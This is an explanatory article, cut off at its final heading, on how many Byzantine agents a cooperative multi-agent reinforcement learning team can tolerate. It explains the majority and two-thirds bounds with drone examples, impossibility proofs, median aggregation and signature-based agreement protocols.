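# How many adversarial agents a learning team can tolerate, and why honest agents must outnumber them

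## What does it mean for a learning team to tolerate adversarial agents?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, uses numerical rewards to learn which actions work best over time. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as the robots in a swarm or the drones in a fleet, learn together and share one reward. Most methods in the field assume that every agent follows the algorithm. Research on Byzantine fault tolerance, which began in distributed computing around 1980, instead assumes that some members may break down or lie and that nobody knows which ones. The designer wants to know how many of these members the others can withstand. The answer is usually a limit on their number, for instance that honest agents must outnumber adversaries. How much that limit matters depends on what the adversaries can corrupt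 and how well the team is still guaranteed to perform in the worst case.

### The cooperative team

The standard model of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Amato (2024) describes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose seven drones search a stretch of coast for a missing boat. The *state* is the full situation at one moment: the positions of the boat and the drones, the wind, and the charge left in each battery. No drone sees all of this. Each one receives an *observation*, such as a camera image and its own position, and keeps a history of what it has seen and done, because a single image is rarely enough. A *policy* is a rule that maps this history to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. All seven drones act at the same step, and their choices form the *joint action*.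 The state and the joint action together determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. The reward is one number for the whole team.

The seven individual policies make up a joint policy, π. Its value is the expected sum of the rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Learning is the search for a joint policy π with a high J(π), the return the team earns if all seven drones carry out their parts of π. If one of them does something else, J(π) no longer predicts the team's return.

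According to Amato, agents most commonly train with pooled information, and afterwards each acts only on its own observations. An adversary can therefore do harm both during training and after deployment, and a defence that works during training may not help after deployment.

### The Byzantine agent

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagined an army camped around a city. Its generals must agree on one plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow the algorithm, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". The three were concerned with computer systems, in which a broken component may send conflicting information to different parts. They thought engineers often overlooked this kind of failure. Lamport later wrote that he chose generals because a problem attracts more attention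 when it comes with a story.

*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) applies the definition to learning teams. A Byzantine agent follows an arbitrary policy and sends arbitrary information, which may differ from one neighbour to the next. The honest agents don't know which agents are Byzantine or how many there actually are. The number matters because the honest agents can't identify the Byzantine ones. If they could, they could ignore those agents' messages, however many there were. Arbitrary behaviour includes staying silent, sending random noise, telling a plausible lie, and behaving well for a thousand steps before attacking once. Byzantine agents may also collude, sending matching false reports that seem to confirm each other.

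Much of what this definition covers is not malicious. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* that a faulty sensor or a failed radio link does no more damage than a deliberate attack on the same messages would, so a guarantee against the attack also covers these faults.

Another reason to plan for the worst case is that an attacker can search for it. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proves that a most harmful adversary exists for any team whose policies no longer change. The attacker can treat the honest agents in such a team as part of the environment, so finding the most damaging behaviour is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Figura and colleagues cite their earlier result that, under one well-known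 training algorithm, even a single self-interested agent can lead all the others to learn policies that serve its objective, however poor those policies are for the team.

Planning for the worst case takes a lot of resources. Lamport and colleagues conclude that the only way to reduce them is to make assumptions about the type of failure, for example that a computer may stop responding but will never give a wrong answer. They rule out such assumptions for systems that need extremely high reliability. Li and colleagues argue that a policy that treats every teammate as a possible enemy becomes too cautious, since an attacker is unlikely to control them all, and they assume one attacker per episode. The usual compromise is to set a maximum number of adversaries but let each of them do anything.

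Even an adversary that can do "anything" has limits in the basic version of the generals' problem. Every message arrives intact and the receiver knows who sent it, so a traitor can't intercept messages or impersonate other generals. If a fleet's radio protocol lets one drone pose as five, it breaks this assumption, and the fleet's owner will undercount the adversaries.

### Messages, updates and actions

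In a *message attack*, the adversary corrupts the messages its teammates receive. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that moves according to the average of the GPS coordinates it receives. An attacker can drag this agent off course by sending it an extreme coordinate. If five teammates tell one of the seven drones that the boat is 10 km along the coast, and the sixth says 610 km, the average is 110 km. The one false report has moved the estimate by 100 km, and a more extreme one would have moved it further. The adversary is also hard to find, because it flies as it should.

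An *update attack* happens while the team is still learning. Each drone uses its own flights to compute a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust the policy to raise the reward, and sends it to a server that combines the gradients from all seven drones. *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (Ganesh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies this arrangement with adversaries who can send the server any values. If the server simply averages the gradients, a corrupted drone could submit an enormous one that points towards leaving the coast unsearched, and every honest drone would receive the spoiled policy. Grounding the corrupted drone afterwards would not repair the policy. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) removes the server, arguing that a single point of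 failure defeats the purpose of a design that trusts nobody.

In an *action attack*, the drone may report truthfully and may have contributed sound gradients, but in flight it abandons its sector or rams a neighbour. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, model a team that announces a planned joint action and a hidden coalition that sees the plan and replaces its own part before execution. The team observes the plan, the reward and the next state, but never the coalition's executed actions. Filtering messages does not prevent this attack, because the damage comes from the executed action.

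Researchers use the same terms for adversaries with quite different powers, so a result about one kind of adversary may not hold for another. The Byzantine agents of Figura and colleagues can both lie and misbehave, while those of Li and colleagues only misbehave. *IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a study of a relaxed generals' problem, lets attackers corrupt communication but not actions.

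### What the team keeps

"Tolerate" can also mean different things. In the generals' problem it means agreement among the honest agents. Suppose one drone spots a shape in the water and orders the others either to converge on it or to carry on. Lamport and colleagues require that all honest receivers follow the same order and that, if the sender is honest, they follow the order it sent. The order doesn't have to be sensible, so a hostile sender can direct every honest drone to the same empty patch of sea without violating either condition.

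Settling for a weaker form of agreement can raise the number of adversarial agents a team can tolerate. Mao and colleagues require only that either enough honest agents act together for the task to succeed or none of them acts. They report that their protocol can then tolerate up to 50% malicious agents, whereas full agreement becomes infeasible beyond 33%. The protocol has a small chance of failing, which an attacker can exploit by guessing the final round of communication.

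Another guarantee is an *estimate with bounded error*. If the honest reports of the boat's position run from 9 to 12 km, a suitable rule for combining reports might keep the estimate within that range whatever the liar sends, though the estimate could still be wrong. Figura and colleagues prove that the honest agents' estimates settle on a common bounded value if the communication network meets certain conditions. They also warn that when a method discards extreme values and averages the rest, adversaries can still shift individual parameters within the permitted interval, and these small distortions may add up to large errors in the function that the team learns.

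*Convergence of learning* concerns the policy that comes out of training. Ganesh and colleagues prove global convergence, meaning that training approaches the best achievable policy rather than getting stuck at a merely local optimum, provided that fewer than half the agents are adversaries. With n agents, f adversaries and a permitted shortfall ε, the number of samples needed grows, up to logarithmic factors, like

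(1 / (nε²)) × (1 + f²/n).

The second bracket is the penalty for tolerating adversaries. For seven drones, it is 1 with no adversaries, about 1.14 with one and about 2.29 with three.

Figura and colleagues prove a weaker result in a harder setting, where there is no server and the adversaries also act in the environment. Their honest agents end up near a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. This policy is locally optimal given that the adversaries are present and acting, so it may be much worse than what a team without adversaries could reach. The proof also assumes that the adversaries' policies eventually settle, which is a significant restriction because an agent that may do anything may also keep changing its behaviour forever.

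The last kind of guarantee is a *floor on reward*. For a joint policy π, let W(π) be the expected return under the most harmful behaviour open to the adversaries. This is the worst-case value, which Sun and Wang call the security value. A team that cares about this floor looks for the policy with the highest W(π), which may not be the policy with the highest J(π). The definition doesn't specify how many agents are adversarial, and the floor depends heavily on the task. If the drones earn one point for each sector searched and one of them refuses to search, the other six still earn six points out of seven. If they earn nothing unless all seven sectors are covered, that one drone brings the floor to zero, even with six honest agents and flawless training.

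A claim that a team "tolerates three adversaries out of seven" is therefore incomplete until someone names the guarantee.

### Counting the agents

From here on, n is the total number of agents, f is the largest number of adversaries a guarantee allows for, and h = n − f is the number of honest agents when there are f adversaries. There may be fewer than f. A *tolerance bound* is a condition on n and f under which a stated guarantee holds whatever the adversaries do.

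Two bounds recur in the literature, n > 2f and n > 3f. Since n = h + f, the first means that honest agents outnumber adversaries (h > f). The second means that there are more than twice as many honest agents as adversaries (h > 2f), so honest agents make up more than two thirds of the team. Roughly, the first bound arises because an equal number of liars can tell an equally credible story, and the second because a liar can also tell different stories to different teammates.

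| Bound | In honest agents | Smallest team for f = 1 | Smallest team for f = 3 | Largest f for n = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 2f | h > f | n = 3, h = 2 | n = 7, h = 4 | 3 |
| n > 3f | h > 2f | n = 4, h = 3 | n = 10, h = 7 | 2 |

To tolerate each further adversary, a team must grow by two agents under the majority condition and by three under the two-thirds condition. The inequalities are strict, which matters most in small teams. Three generals with one traitor are exactly two-thirds loyal, and Lamport and colleagues show that they cannot guarantee agreement with ordinary, forgeable messages. The seven drones satisfy n > 2f with up to three adversaries, but n > 3f with at most two. An operator who takes the limit of three from a convergence theorem therefore overestimates by one how many adversaries the fleet can tolerate when it has to agree on orders.

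Notation varies between papers, and sometimes within one. In the main text of Mao and colleagues, n counts only the honest agents and t counts the attackers, so their example with n = 5 and t = 1 has six agents, or n = 6, f = 1 and h = 5 in the notation used here. In an appendix to the same paper, n counts the whole team. This can be confusing, because when n counts only honest agents, the two-thirds condition becomes n > 2t, which looks exactly like the majority condition. Sun and colleagues count the corrupted messages that a single agent receives and require fewer than (n − 1)/2 of them, since an agent does not send messages to itself. For seven drones, that allows at most two corrupted messages. Figura and colleagues use H to limit the number of adversaries among each honest agent's neighbours, so a large network may contain many more than H in total.

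## Why must more than half of the agents be honest?

The majority condition, n > 2f, follows from an argument about two situations that an outside observer can't tell apart. The argument applies to every method of combining reports, from a simple average to a complex learning algorithm.

### Two worlds with the same reports

Take six agents, of which up to three may be adversaries. Each agent sends one number to a server, and the server must output a number close to the average of the honest agents' values. Agents 1, 2 and 3 report −1. Agents 4, 5 and 6 report +1. Two different worlds would produce these reports:

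- In the *low world*, agents 1 to 3 are honest and the right answer is −1. Agents 4 to 6 are adversaries who have agreed to report +1.
- In the *high world*, agents 4 to 6 are honest and the right answer is +1. Agents 1 to 3 are adversaries who have agreed to report −1.

The server receives the same six numbers from the same six senders in both worlds, so a deterministic algorithm outputs the same number x in both. Its error is |x + 1| in the low world and |x − 1| in the high world. These errors add up to at least 2, the distance between −1 and +1, so at least one of them is 1 or more. If the two groups report −1000 and +1000 instead, the error is at least 1000 in at least one world. The reports can be arbitrarily far apart, so no finite limit on the error holds for every such pair of worlds.

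Randomising the algorithm does not help, because its output has the same probability distribution in both worlds. If it came within ½ of the right answer with probability at least 2/3 in each world, then with probability at least 1/3 a single output would lie within ½ of both −1 and +1, which is impossible.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to prove that no algorithm is robust once f ≥ n/2. In its setting, each honest agent has a preferred model and supplies data consistent with it. The algorithm should output a model close to the average of the honest agents' preferences. Its error may be up to C times the largest disagreement between honest agents, plus an arbitrarily small margin. In the low and high worlds the honest agents agree perfectly, so that disagreement is zero and a larger C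 doesn't help. If n is odd, one agent is left over and reports 0. With seven agents and f = 4, for example, three report −1, three report +1 and one reports 0. Either group of three may be the only honest agents.

In this proof, the adversaries supply exactly the data that honest agents would supply in the other world, so nothing they do looks like an attack. The paper's main theorem concerns convex learning problems, in which every local optimum is also a global one, and methods that recover an agent's preferred model from enough of its data. Under these conditions, an attacker who can steer the shared model with false gradients that converge over time can steer it just as well by running the algorithm correctly on fabricated data. Checking each drone's calculations would therefore not protect the server. The theorem doesn't cover most deep networks, but the impossibility proof doesn't rely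 on convexity.

The lie doesn't have to be large, either. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) gives a version of the argument with two agents, each with a cost function. Suppose two drones want to meet where their total travel cost is lowest, and the server must choose a point within 1 km of the honest drone's best location. The adversary copies the honest drone's cost function and shifts it by 2.1 km. Because the server can't tell which drone is honest, its point would have to be within 1 km of both drones' best locations, which is impossible when they are 2.1 km apart. The same argument rules out any other guaranteed accuracy if the shift is slightly more than twice that distance.

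### The premises

Farhadkhani and colleagues don't list the premises of their proof, but they can be read off their definition of a robust algorithm.

The server cannot tell the low world from the high world because it receives only the reports. If it also had a satellite image of the coast, it could tell them apart.

Any group of n − f agents may be the honest one. If the operator knew that agent 1 ran on tamper-proof hardware, the operator could rule out the high world, in which agent 1 lies, and the server could safely answer −1.

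The server also has no trusted data. If it had a few search flights of its own that no adversary could tamper with, it could test each group's claims against them.

Designers who need to tolerate adversaries in half the team or more have to give up at least one of these premises.

### The mean and the median

When honest agents outnumber adversaries, a simple aggregation rule is enough to estimate a single number. For example, three honest drones might place the missing boat 9, 10 and 11 km along the coast, while adversaries report 1000 km.

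| False reports | All reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9, 10, 11 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9, 10, 11, 1000 | 257.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9, 10, 11, 1000, 1000 | 406 | 11 |
| 3 | 9, 10, 11, 1000, 1000, 1000 | 505 | 505.5 |

One false report can ruin the mean, as it did for the seven drones. The median depends only on the middle of the sorted list. With three honest agents, two false reports can raise it only to the highest honest value, even if the adversaries claim a million kilometres. A third false report makes half the team adversarial. The two middle reports are then 11 and 1000, so the median jumps to their average, 505.5. Taking the lower of the two would give 11 here, but all three adversaries could then report −1000, making the output −1000.

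The median stays within the honest range whenever n > 2f. Let a be the smallest honest report and b the largest, and suppose that the median were greater than b. If n is odd, the median and all the reports after it in the sorted list would be greater than b. If n is even, the median is the average of the two middle reports, so the larger of these and all the reports after it would be greater than b. Either way, at least half of the reports would be greater than b, and they would all have to come from adversaries because no honest report is greater than b. But there are at most f adversaries, and f is less than n/2. The median therefore can't exceed b, and by the same reasoning it can't fall below a. This holds even if the adversaries collude and read every honest report before sending their own.

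Statisticians measure this kind of resistance with the breakdown point, which *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis. For a finite sample, it is the smallest share of the reports that someone must alter to push the result arbitrarily far away. It is 1/n for the mean and about 1/2 for the median. If a rule shifts with the data, so that adding 5 to every report adds 5 to the result, its breakdown point can't be higher than the median's. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) credits David Donoho with the exact limit for such rules, which is that (n + 1)/2 false reports, rounded down, are always enough to break them. That is three reports out of five or six, and four out of seven. One fewer than this limit is the largest f for which n > 2f.

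Davies and Gather illustrate the limit with the reports 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3 and three more that repeat this pattern a large distance away. If a rule's estimate shifts with the data, nothing in the reports determines which cluster it should favor. If the copy is slightly off, with 1.51 in place of 1.5, the median still breaks down, but one can construct a rule that doesn't. Such a rule offers little protection against an adversary who knows the honest reports and can therefore copy them exactly.

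The restriction to rules that shift with the data is necessary because other rules can have a breakdown point of 1. A server that always answers "10 km" does, and so does a more sensible one that uses prior knowledge of where the boat can be, for example by limiting its estimate to a search area 20 km long. "Breakdown" here means an unlimited error, so a rule can avoid it and still be far off. If half the drones report 0 km and the other half report 20 km, the server's estimate will be wrong by at least 10 km either when the boat is at 0 km or when it is at 20 km.

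### Detecting a lie and correcting it

Two honest drones may report slightly different positions for the same boat, but if they run the same calculation on the same data, their answers should be identical, so the server can compare them directly. Gupta and Vaidya (2019) apply this to training in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, where the server sends the same piece of data to several agents and asks each for the gradient.

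Suppose f = 2. If the server asks for two copies, both may come from adversaries who return the same false gradient, and the server won't detect the lie. If it asks for three, at least one copy is honest, so three matching copies must be correct, and a mismatch means someone has lied. Detecting a lie therefore takes f + 1 copies, but the server still can't tell who lied, because the odd one out may be the only honest agent.

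Correcting an error takes 2f + 1 copies, where f is the maximum number of adversaries. Suppose f is two. With four copies, two honest agents may face two adversaries who have agreed on a false answer, and the server cannot tell which pair is honest, as in the two-worlds problem. With five, at least three copies are honest and identical, while at most two can agree on anything else. The majority answer is therefore correct, and the server can identify any agent that returned a different one as adversarial.

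Gupta and Vaidya use the difference between the two numbers to reduce computation. Their server first requests f + 1 copies of each gradient and requests f more only if they don't match. It then excludes the agents that lied. Each correction exposes at least one adversary, so the server needs the extra copies in at most f rounds. In all other rounds, training uses at least one in every f + 1 gradients that the agents compute. An earlier scheme, which always collects enough copies for a correction, uses one in 2f + 1. With f = 2, training uses at least a third of the gradients in those rounds, compared with a fifth under the earlier scheme.

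Checking only some rounds, chosen at random, saves more. If the server checks each round with probability q, the expected share of useful gradients is at least

1 − q × 2f/(2f + 1).

With f = 2 and q = 0.1, this is 92%. An adversary that tampers with its gradient in half of the rounds has at most a 0.6% chance of going undetected for 100 rounds. But some false gradients affect the policy before the server catches it. Gupta and Vaidya accept this because they assume a training method that converges from any starting point, so training can recover once the adversaries stop or the server removes them.

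Comparing copies shows only whether the agents did the calculation correctly. If a corrupted drone made up the flight data, every honest agent will compute the same gradient from it, and the server will accept the result.

### What a majority does not buy

The median is guaranteed to fall within the range of the honest reports, but those reports can be wrong or far apart. If fog makes all three honest drones place the boat 2 km too far north, the median will also be too far north. If their reports are 2, 10 and 30 km, the guarantee allows any result from 2 to 30 km.

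Adversaries can also choose, within limits, where in the honest range the result falls. In the five-drone example, two false reports of 11.5 km look plausible, yet they move the median from 10 to 11, just as two reports of 1000 km would. The fewer adversaries there are, the less they can move the result. With one adversary among seven drones, the median always lies between the third and fourth of the six honest reports in sorted order. With three adversaries, it can be any of the four honest reports, including the lowest and the highest.

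Part of this error is unavoidable under any rule. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this with an example in which f = 2, agents 1, 2 and 3 report 0, and agents 4 and 5 report 1. If agents 1 to 3 are the honest ones, they agree perfectly, so a robust algorithm must output 0. If agents 3 to 5 are the honest ones instead, their average is 2/3, but the reports are the same, so the algorithm still outputs 0 and its error is 2/3. In general, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than f/(n − f) times the largest disagreement between honest agents. For seven agents, this factor is 1/6 with one adversary and 3/4 with three.

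An exact answer is possible only if the agents' information overlaps heavily. Liu and colleagues give the condition for agents that each have a cost function: any n − 2f of them must have the same best answer as any group of n − f that contains them. For seven drones and f = 3, n − 2f is 1, so any honest drone could have found the answer alone. Real data are noisy, so the best answers of such groups usually differ somewhat. If they differ by up to ε, Liu and colleagues show that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error below ε, but one that needs heavy computation can guarantee an error of at most 2ε. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) prove in *Robust Distributed Learning* that, in shared training, differences between honest agents can even lower the breakdown point below one half.

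A majority also doesn't ensure that honest agents agree when no trusted server collects the reports. Suppose the five drones exchange reports directly and each computes its own median. The two adversaries can both send 1000 to one honest drone and −1000 to another. The first drone then places the boat at 11 km and the second at 9 km. Both estimates lie within the honest range, but the two drones will fly to different places.

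## Why can agreement require more than two thirds to be honest?

Two adversaries among five drones can leave the honest drones with different medians by sending them different reports. If the honest drones first made sure they all held the same list of reports, their medians would match. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that, without digital signatures, this requires the total number of drones to be more than three times the number of adversaries (n > 3f), so five drones can do it with one adversary but not two.

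According to a later note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, engineers had generally assumed that a system of three computers could tolerate one faulty computer. Three computers with one fault satisfy the majority condition, n > 2f, and a trusted server could take the median of their reports. But the assumption can fail when there is no server and the computers have to rely on each other's reports.

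### The generals' problem

Pease and colleagues call their goal *interactive consistency*. Each agent starts with a private value, such as a sensor reading. By exchanging messages, each honest agent builds a list with one entry for every agent. All the honest agents must end up with the same list, in which the entry for each honest agent is its true value and the entry for an adversary can be anything. The honest agents don't have to identify the adversaries.

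Lamport and colleagues later reduced the problem to a single entry, the order that one general sends to the others. Their generals' problem has two conditions. *Agreement* means that all honest receivers settle on the same order, and *validity* means that if the sender is honest, they settle on the order it sent.

Computer scientists also call this problem broadcast. If every agent takes a turn as the sender, the honest agents end up with identical lists, so any fixed rule they all apply to the list gives them the same result.

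In consensus, a closely related problem, every agent starts with a proposal and the honest agents must all choose the same one. If all the honest agents start with the same proposal, they must choose it, a requirement called *strong validity*. When honest agents outnumber adversaries, a majority vote over an agreed list of proposals satisfies this requirement.

A shared radio channel doesn't solve the problem, even though every drone hears the same transmission. Lamport and colleagues consider the wired equivalent, in which a faulty unit can send a marginal signal along a shared wire that some computers read as 0 and others as 1. The computers then have to compare what they read, which brings back the original problem.

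### Three agents and one liar

Suppose a leader and two other drones must decide whether to converge on a shape in the water or carry on searching. The leader tells drone 1 to converge, but drone 2 claims that the leader told it to carry on. Drone 1 can't tell which of them is lying. If drone 2 is lying, validity requires drone 1 to obey the leader, so drone 1 must converge whenever it receives these messages. But if the leader is lying and gave the two drones different orders, drone 2 must carry on by the same reasoning, and the two honest drones split up.

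Lamport and colleagues present this argument but warn readers to be very suspicious of it, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The argument doesn't rule out, for example, that a few more rounds of questions would expose the liar.

Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, give an argument that covers any number of rounds. Suppose there were a consensus protocol with which drones A, B and C could tolerate one adversary. Make two copies of each drone, have all six follow the protocol exactly, and connect them in a ring:

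A₀ – B₀ – C₀ – A₁ – B₁ – C₁ – back to A₀

The copies marked 0 start with the proposal "carry on", and those marked 1 start with "converge". Each copy has one neighbour of each of the other two types, just as it would in a team of three, so it can't tell that it is in a ring. Now look at three neighbouring pairs:

- B₀ and C₀ both start with "carry on". For all they know, they are the two honest members of a team in which A is an adversary that sends B the messages of A₀ and sends C the messages of A₁. Strong validity requires both to carry on.
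- A₁ and B₁ both start with "converge". They could be the honest members of a team in which C is an adversary that sends A the messages of C₀ and sends B the messages of C₁. Strong validity requires both to converge.
- C₀ and A₁ could be the honest members of a team in which B is an adversary that sends C the messages of B₀ and sends A the messages of B₁. Agreement requires them to make the same choice, yet C₀ carries on and A₁ converges.

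The protocol therefore can't exist. Letting the drones make random choices doesn't help, because at least one of the three requirements fails in any run of the ring, so at least one of the three teams must fail with probability 1/3 or more. The broadcast version is impossible too, because three drones that could broadcast reliably could reach agreement by taking turns as the sender and then voting.

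The result extends to larger teams by grouping. Suppose six drones had a protocol that tolerated two adversaries. Three computers could then run it by simulating two drones each. If one computer were hostile, only two of the simulated drones would misbehave, which the protocol could handle. The three computers would then tolerate one adversary among them, which is impossible. The same argument rules out such a protocol for every team of three or more with n ≤ 3f. For seven drones and f = 3, the computers would simulate three, two and two drones.

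Lamport and colleagues show that settling for approximate agreement doesn't help either. Suppose one of three drones leads by sending a time to the other two. Honest receivers only have to settle on times within ten minutes of each other and, if the leader is honest, within ten minutes of the time it sent. The leader could send 1:00 to mean "converge" and 2:00 to mean "carry on". A receiver that settles on 1:10 or earlier converges, and one that settles on 1:50 or later carries on. A receiver with a time in between asks the other and copies its decision, or carries on if the other is undecided too. Two honest receivers' times are at most ten minutes apart, so they can't make opposite decisions, and they would have reached exact agreement after all.

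The limit applies when all the honest agents must agree, whatever the adversaries do. Mao and colleagues exceed it by requiring only part of the team to agree. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report language-model teams that stayed accurate when more than a third of their agents were adversarial, though the result covers only the attacks they tested.

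### A fourth agent

With four drones, one of them a liar, the protocol of Pease and colleagues takes two rounds. In the first, the leader sends its order to the other three. In the second, each receiver tells the other two what it heard. Each receiver then has three reports of the order, one from the leader and two from the other receivers, and follows the majority.

If the leader is honest and sends "converge", every honest receiver hears "converge" from both the leader and the other honest receiver, and the liar can contribute only the third report. If the leader is the liar, all three receivers are honest and pass on exactly what they heard, so they end up with the same three reports and make the same choice. If the three reports are all different, they use the same default.

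For more adversaries, Lamport and colleagues repeat this step over f + 1 rounds, with reports about reports. The number of messages rises quickly. With seven drones and f = 2, the leader sends 6 messages, and the receivers send 30 reports of what they heard, then 120 reports about those reports. The total is 156 messages for one order and 1,092 for a full list of seven values. If each value were a policy with a million four-byte parameters, compiling the list once would take about 4.4 gigabytes of radio traffic.

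In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong found protocols that need far fewer messages in large teams. They also proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds.

### Overlapping groups

The third f comes from a different calculation. Suppose a drone checks an order with its teammates before acting, and counts its own vote among the replies. Up to f adversaries may stay silent, so the drone can't safely wait for more than n − f replies. But the silent agents may be honest drones with slow connections, in which case all f adversaries could be among those that replied.

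A second drone also waits for n − f replies, perhaps from a different group. Since there are only n agents, the two groups share at least

2(n − f) − n = n − 2f

members. If all the shared members are adversaries, they can confirm "converge" to one drone and "carry on" to the other. An honest agent confirms only one order, so a single honest agent in the overlap is enough to prevent this. There is sure to be one only if the overlap is larger than f, which means n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

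| n | f | Replies a drone can wait for | Smallest overlap | Honest agent in every overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | No |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 | No |

Distributed-systems researchers call such a group a quorum. Pease and colleagues use the same idea in their general protocol, even though their agents know how long messages take. An agent accepts a value at once if more than (n + f)/2 agents consistently support it. Any two groups of that size share more than f members, so they can't support different values. The n − f honest agents can form such a group on their own exactly when n > 3f.

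### What signatures change

The ring argument depends on forgery. To deceive B₀ and C₀, the adversary A has to imitate everything on the other side of the ring, including B₁ and C₁, so it must produce messages that the honest drones B and C would have sent if they had started with a different proposal. Digital signatures make this impossible, because only the owner can create a signature but anyone can check it.

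Three drones can tolerate one liar if they sign their messages. If a hostile leader signs "converge" for one drone and "carry on" for the other, the two drones discover the lie when they exchange the signed orders. Both then follow the same default.

Larger teams need protection against an order that arrives at the last moment. Suppose a hostile leader and an accomplice hold back a signed "converge" until the final round, then send it to only one honest drone, which has no time to pass it on. Dolev and Strong published a protocol in 1983 that prevents this, and Decentralized Thoughts (2019) describes its guarantee. In round k, an agent accepts an order only if the order carries k different signatures, including the leader's. The first time the agent accepts an order, it adds its own signature and forwards the order to everyone. After f + 1 rounds, the agent follows the order if it has accepted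 exactly one, and otherwise follows the default.

An order that arrives in the final round must carry f + 1 signatures. At least one comes from an honest agent, which has already sent the order to everybody. All honest agents therefore accept the same orders. This works for any f < n, so even if five of the seven drones are adversaries, the other two will agree.

Consensus with strong validity still requires honest agents to outnumber adversaries, for much the same reason as in the two-worlds argument. If three drones propose "carry on", three propose "converge" and up to three may be adversaries, each group must keep to its own proposal in case its members are the only honest ones. But all six may be honest, and then the protocol fails to produce agreement. Signatures can't prevent this, because the failure doesn't depend on forged messages.

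The two guarantees explain why the 1980 paper and the later note seem to contradict each other. According to the note, 2f + 1 computers are enough with signatures, while the paper proves interactive consistency for any number of faults. A team can obtain identical lists at any f, but a vote over the list is meaningful only if most of the agents are honest.

*Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* presents protocols that reach this optimal limit, n = 2f + 1, in an average of 10 rounds regardless of team size if the attacker chooses which agents to control in advance, or 16 if it can choose them while the protocol runs. Dolev and Strong's protocol takes f + 1 rounds, which is only four for seven drones with three adversaries. The newer protocols save time only in teams that must tolerate ten or more adversaries.

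A signature proves only who sent a message, so a signed message can still be false. An attacker who steals a drone's signing key can also send messages as that drone, so the drone then counts as an adversary.

### What timing changes

Dolev and Strong's protocol runs in rounds, so each drone has to know when a round is over. That requires a known limit on how long a message can take. If the designer sets the limit too low, honest drones with poor connections will miss deadlines and count as faulty, and the total number of faulty drones may then exceed what the protocol can tolerate.

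Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied two more realistic assumptions. In the first, message delay has a limit, but nobody knows what it is. In the second, the limit is known but applies only after some unknown moment, and messages before then may arrive late or never. Under either assumption, consensus again requires n > 3f, with or without signatures.

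Their proof needs only three drones, P, Q and R, of which one may be an adversary:

- If R is dead and P and Q both propose "carry on", they must eventually decide to carry on without hearing from R.
- If P is dead and Q and R both propose "converge", they must eventually decide to converge without hearing from P.
- Now suppose P proposes "carry on", R proposes "converge", and Q is an adversary that behaves towards each as if it shared that drone's proposal. The messages between P and R are delayed until both have decided. P carries on because R appears to be dead, and R converges because P appears to be dead.

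Q signs contradictory statements with its own key. P and R could expose Q by comparing the statements, but the comparison comes too late. For larger teams with n ≤ 3f, three groups replace the three drones.

When n > 3f, Dwork and colleagues prevent such splits with locks. An agent may propose an order only after n − f agents have declared it acceptable, and it decides on that order once 2f + 1 agents have locked onto it. With seven drones and f = 2, both thresholds are five. At least three of the five drones that locked are honest and will reject any rival order, so at most four drones might accept a rival, which needs five. Long delays can postpone the decision but can't cause disagreement.

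Some of this requirement comes from delays alone. If faulty agents never lie and only stop working, a team can tolerate any number of them when there is a known limit on how long messages take. Without that limit, Dwork and colleagues show that more than half the agents must keep working (n > 2f), because two halves that can't reach each other might each conclude that the other had stopped and make different decisions.

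Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that if no limit on delays ever takes effect, every protocol might run forever, even with only one faulty member.

| Message delays | Signatures | Guarantee | Condition | Largest f for n = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known limit | No | Broadcast or consensus | n > 3f | 2 |
| Known limit | Yes | Broadcast | f < n | 5, since with 6 only one honest drone is left |
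| Known limit | Yes | Consensus with strong validity | n > 2f | 3 |
| Limit unknown, or applies only eventually | With or without | Consensus with strong validity | n > 3f | 2 |
| No limit | With or without | Consensus that always finishes | Impossible for f ≥ 1 | 0 |

An operator who relies on signatures to tolerate three adversaries among seven drones therefore also relies on the radio link. If an attacker can jam the link for long enough, the team can tolerate only two adversaries.

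### Agreeing on a vector

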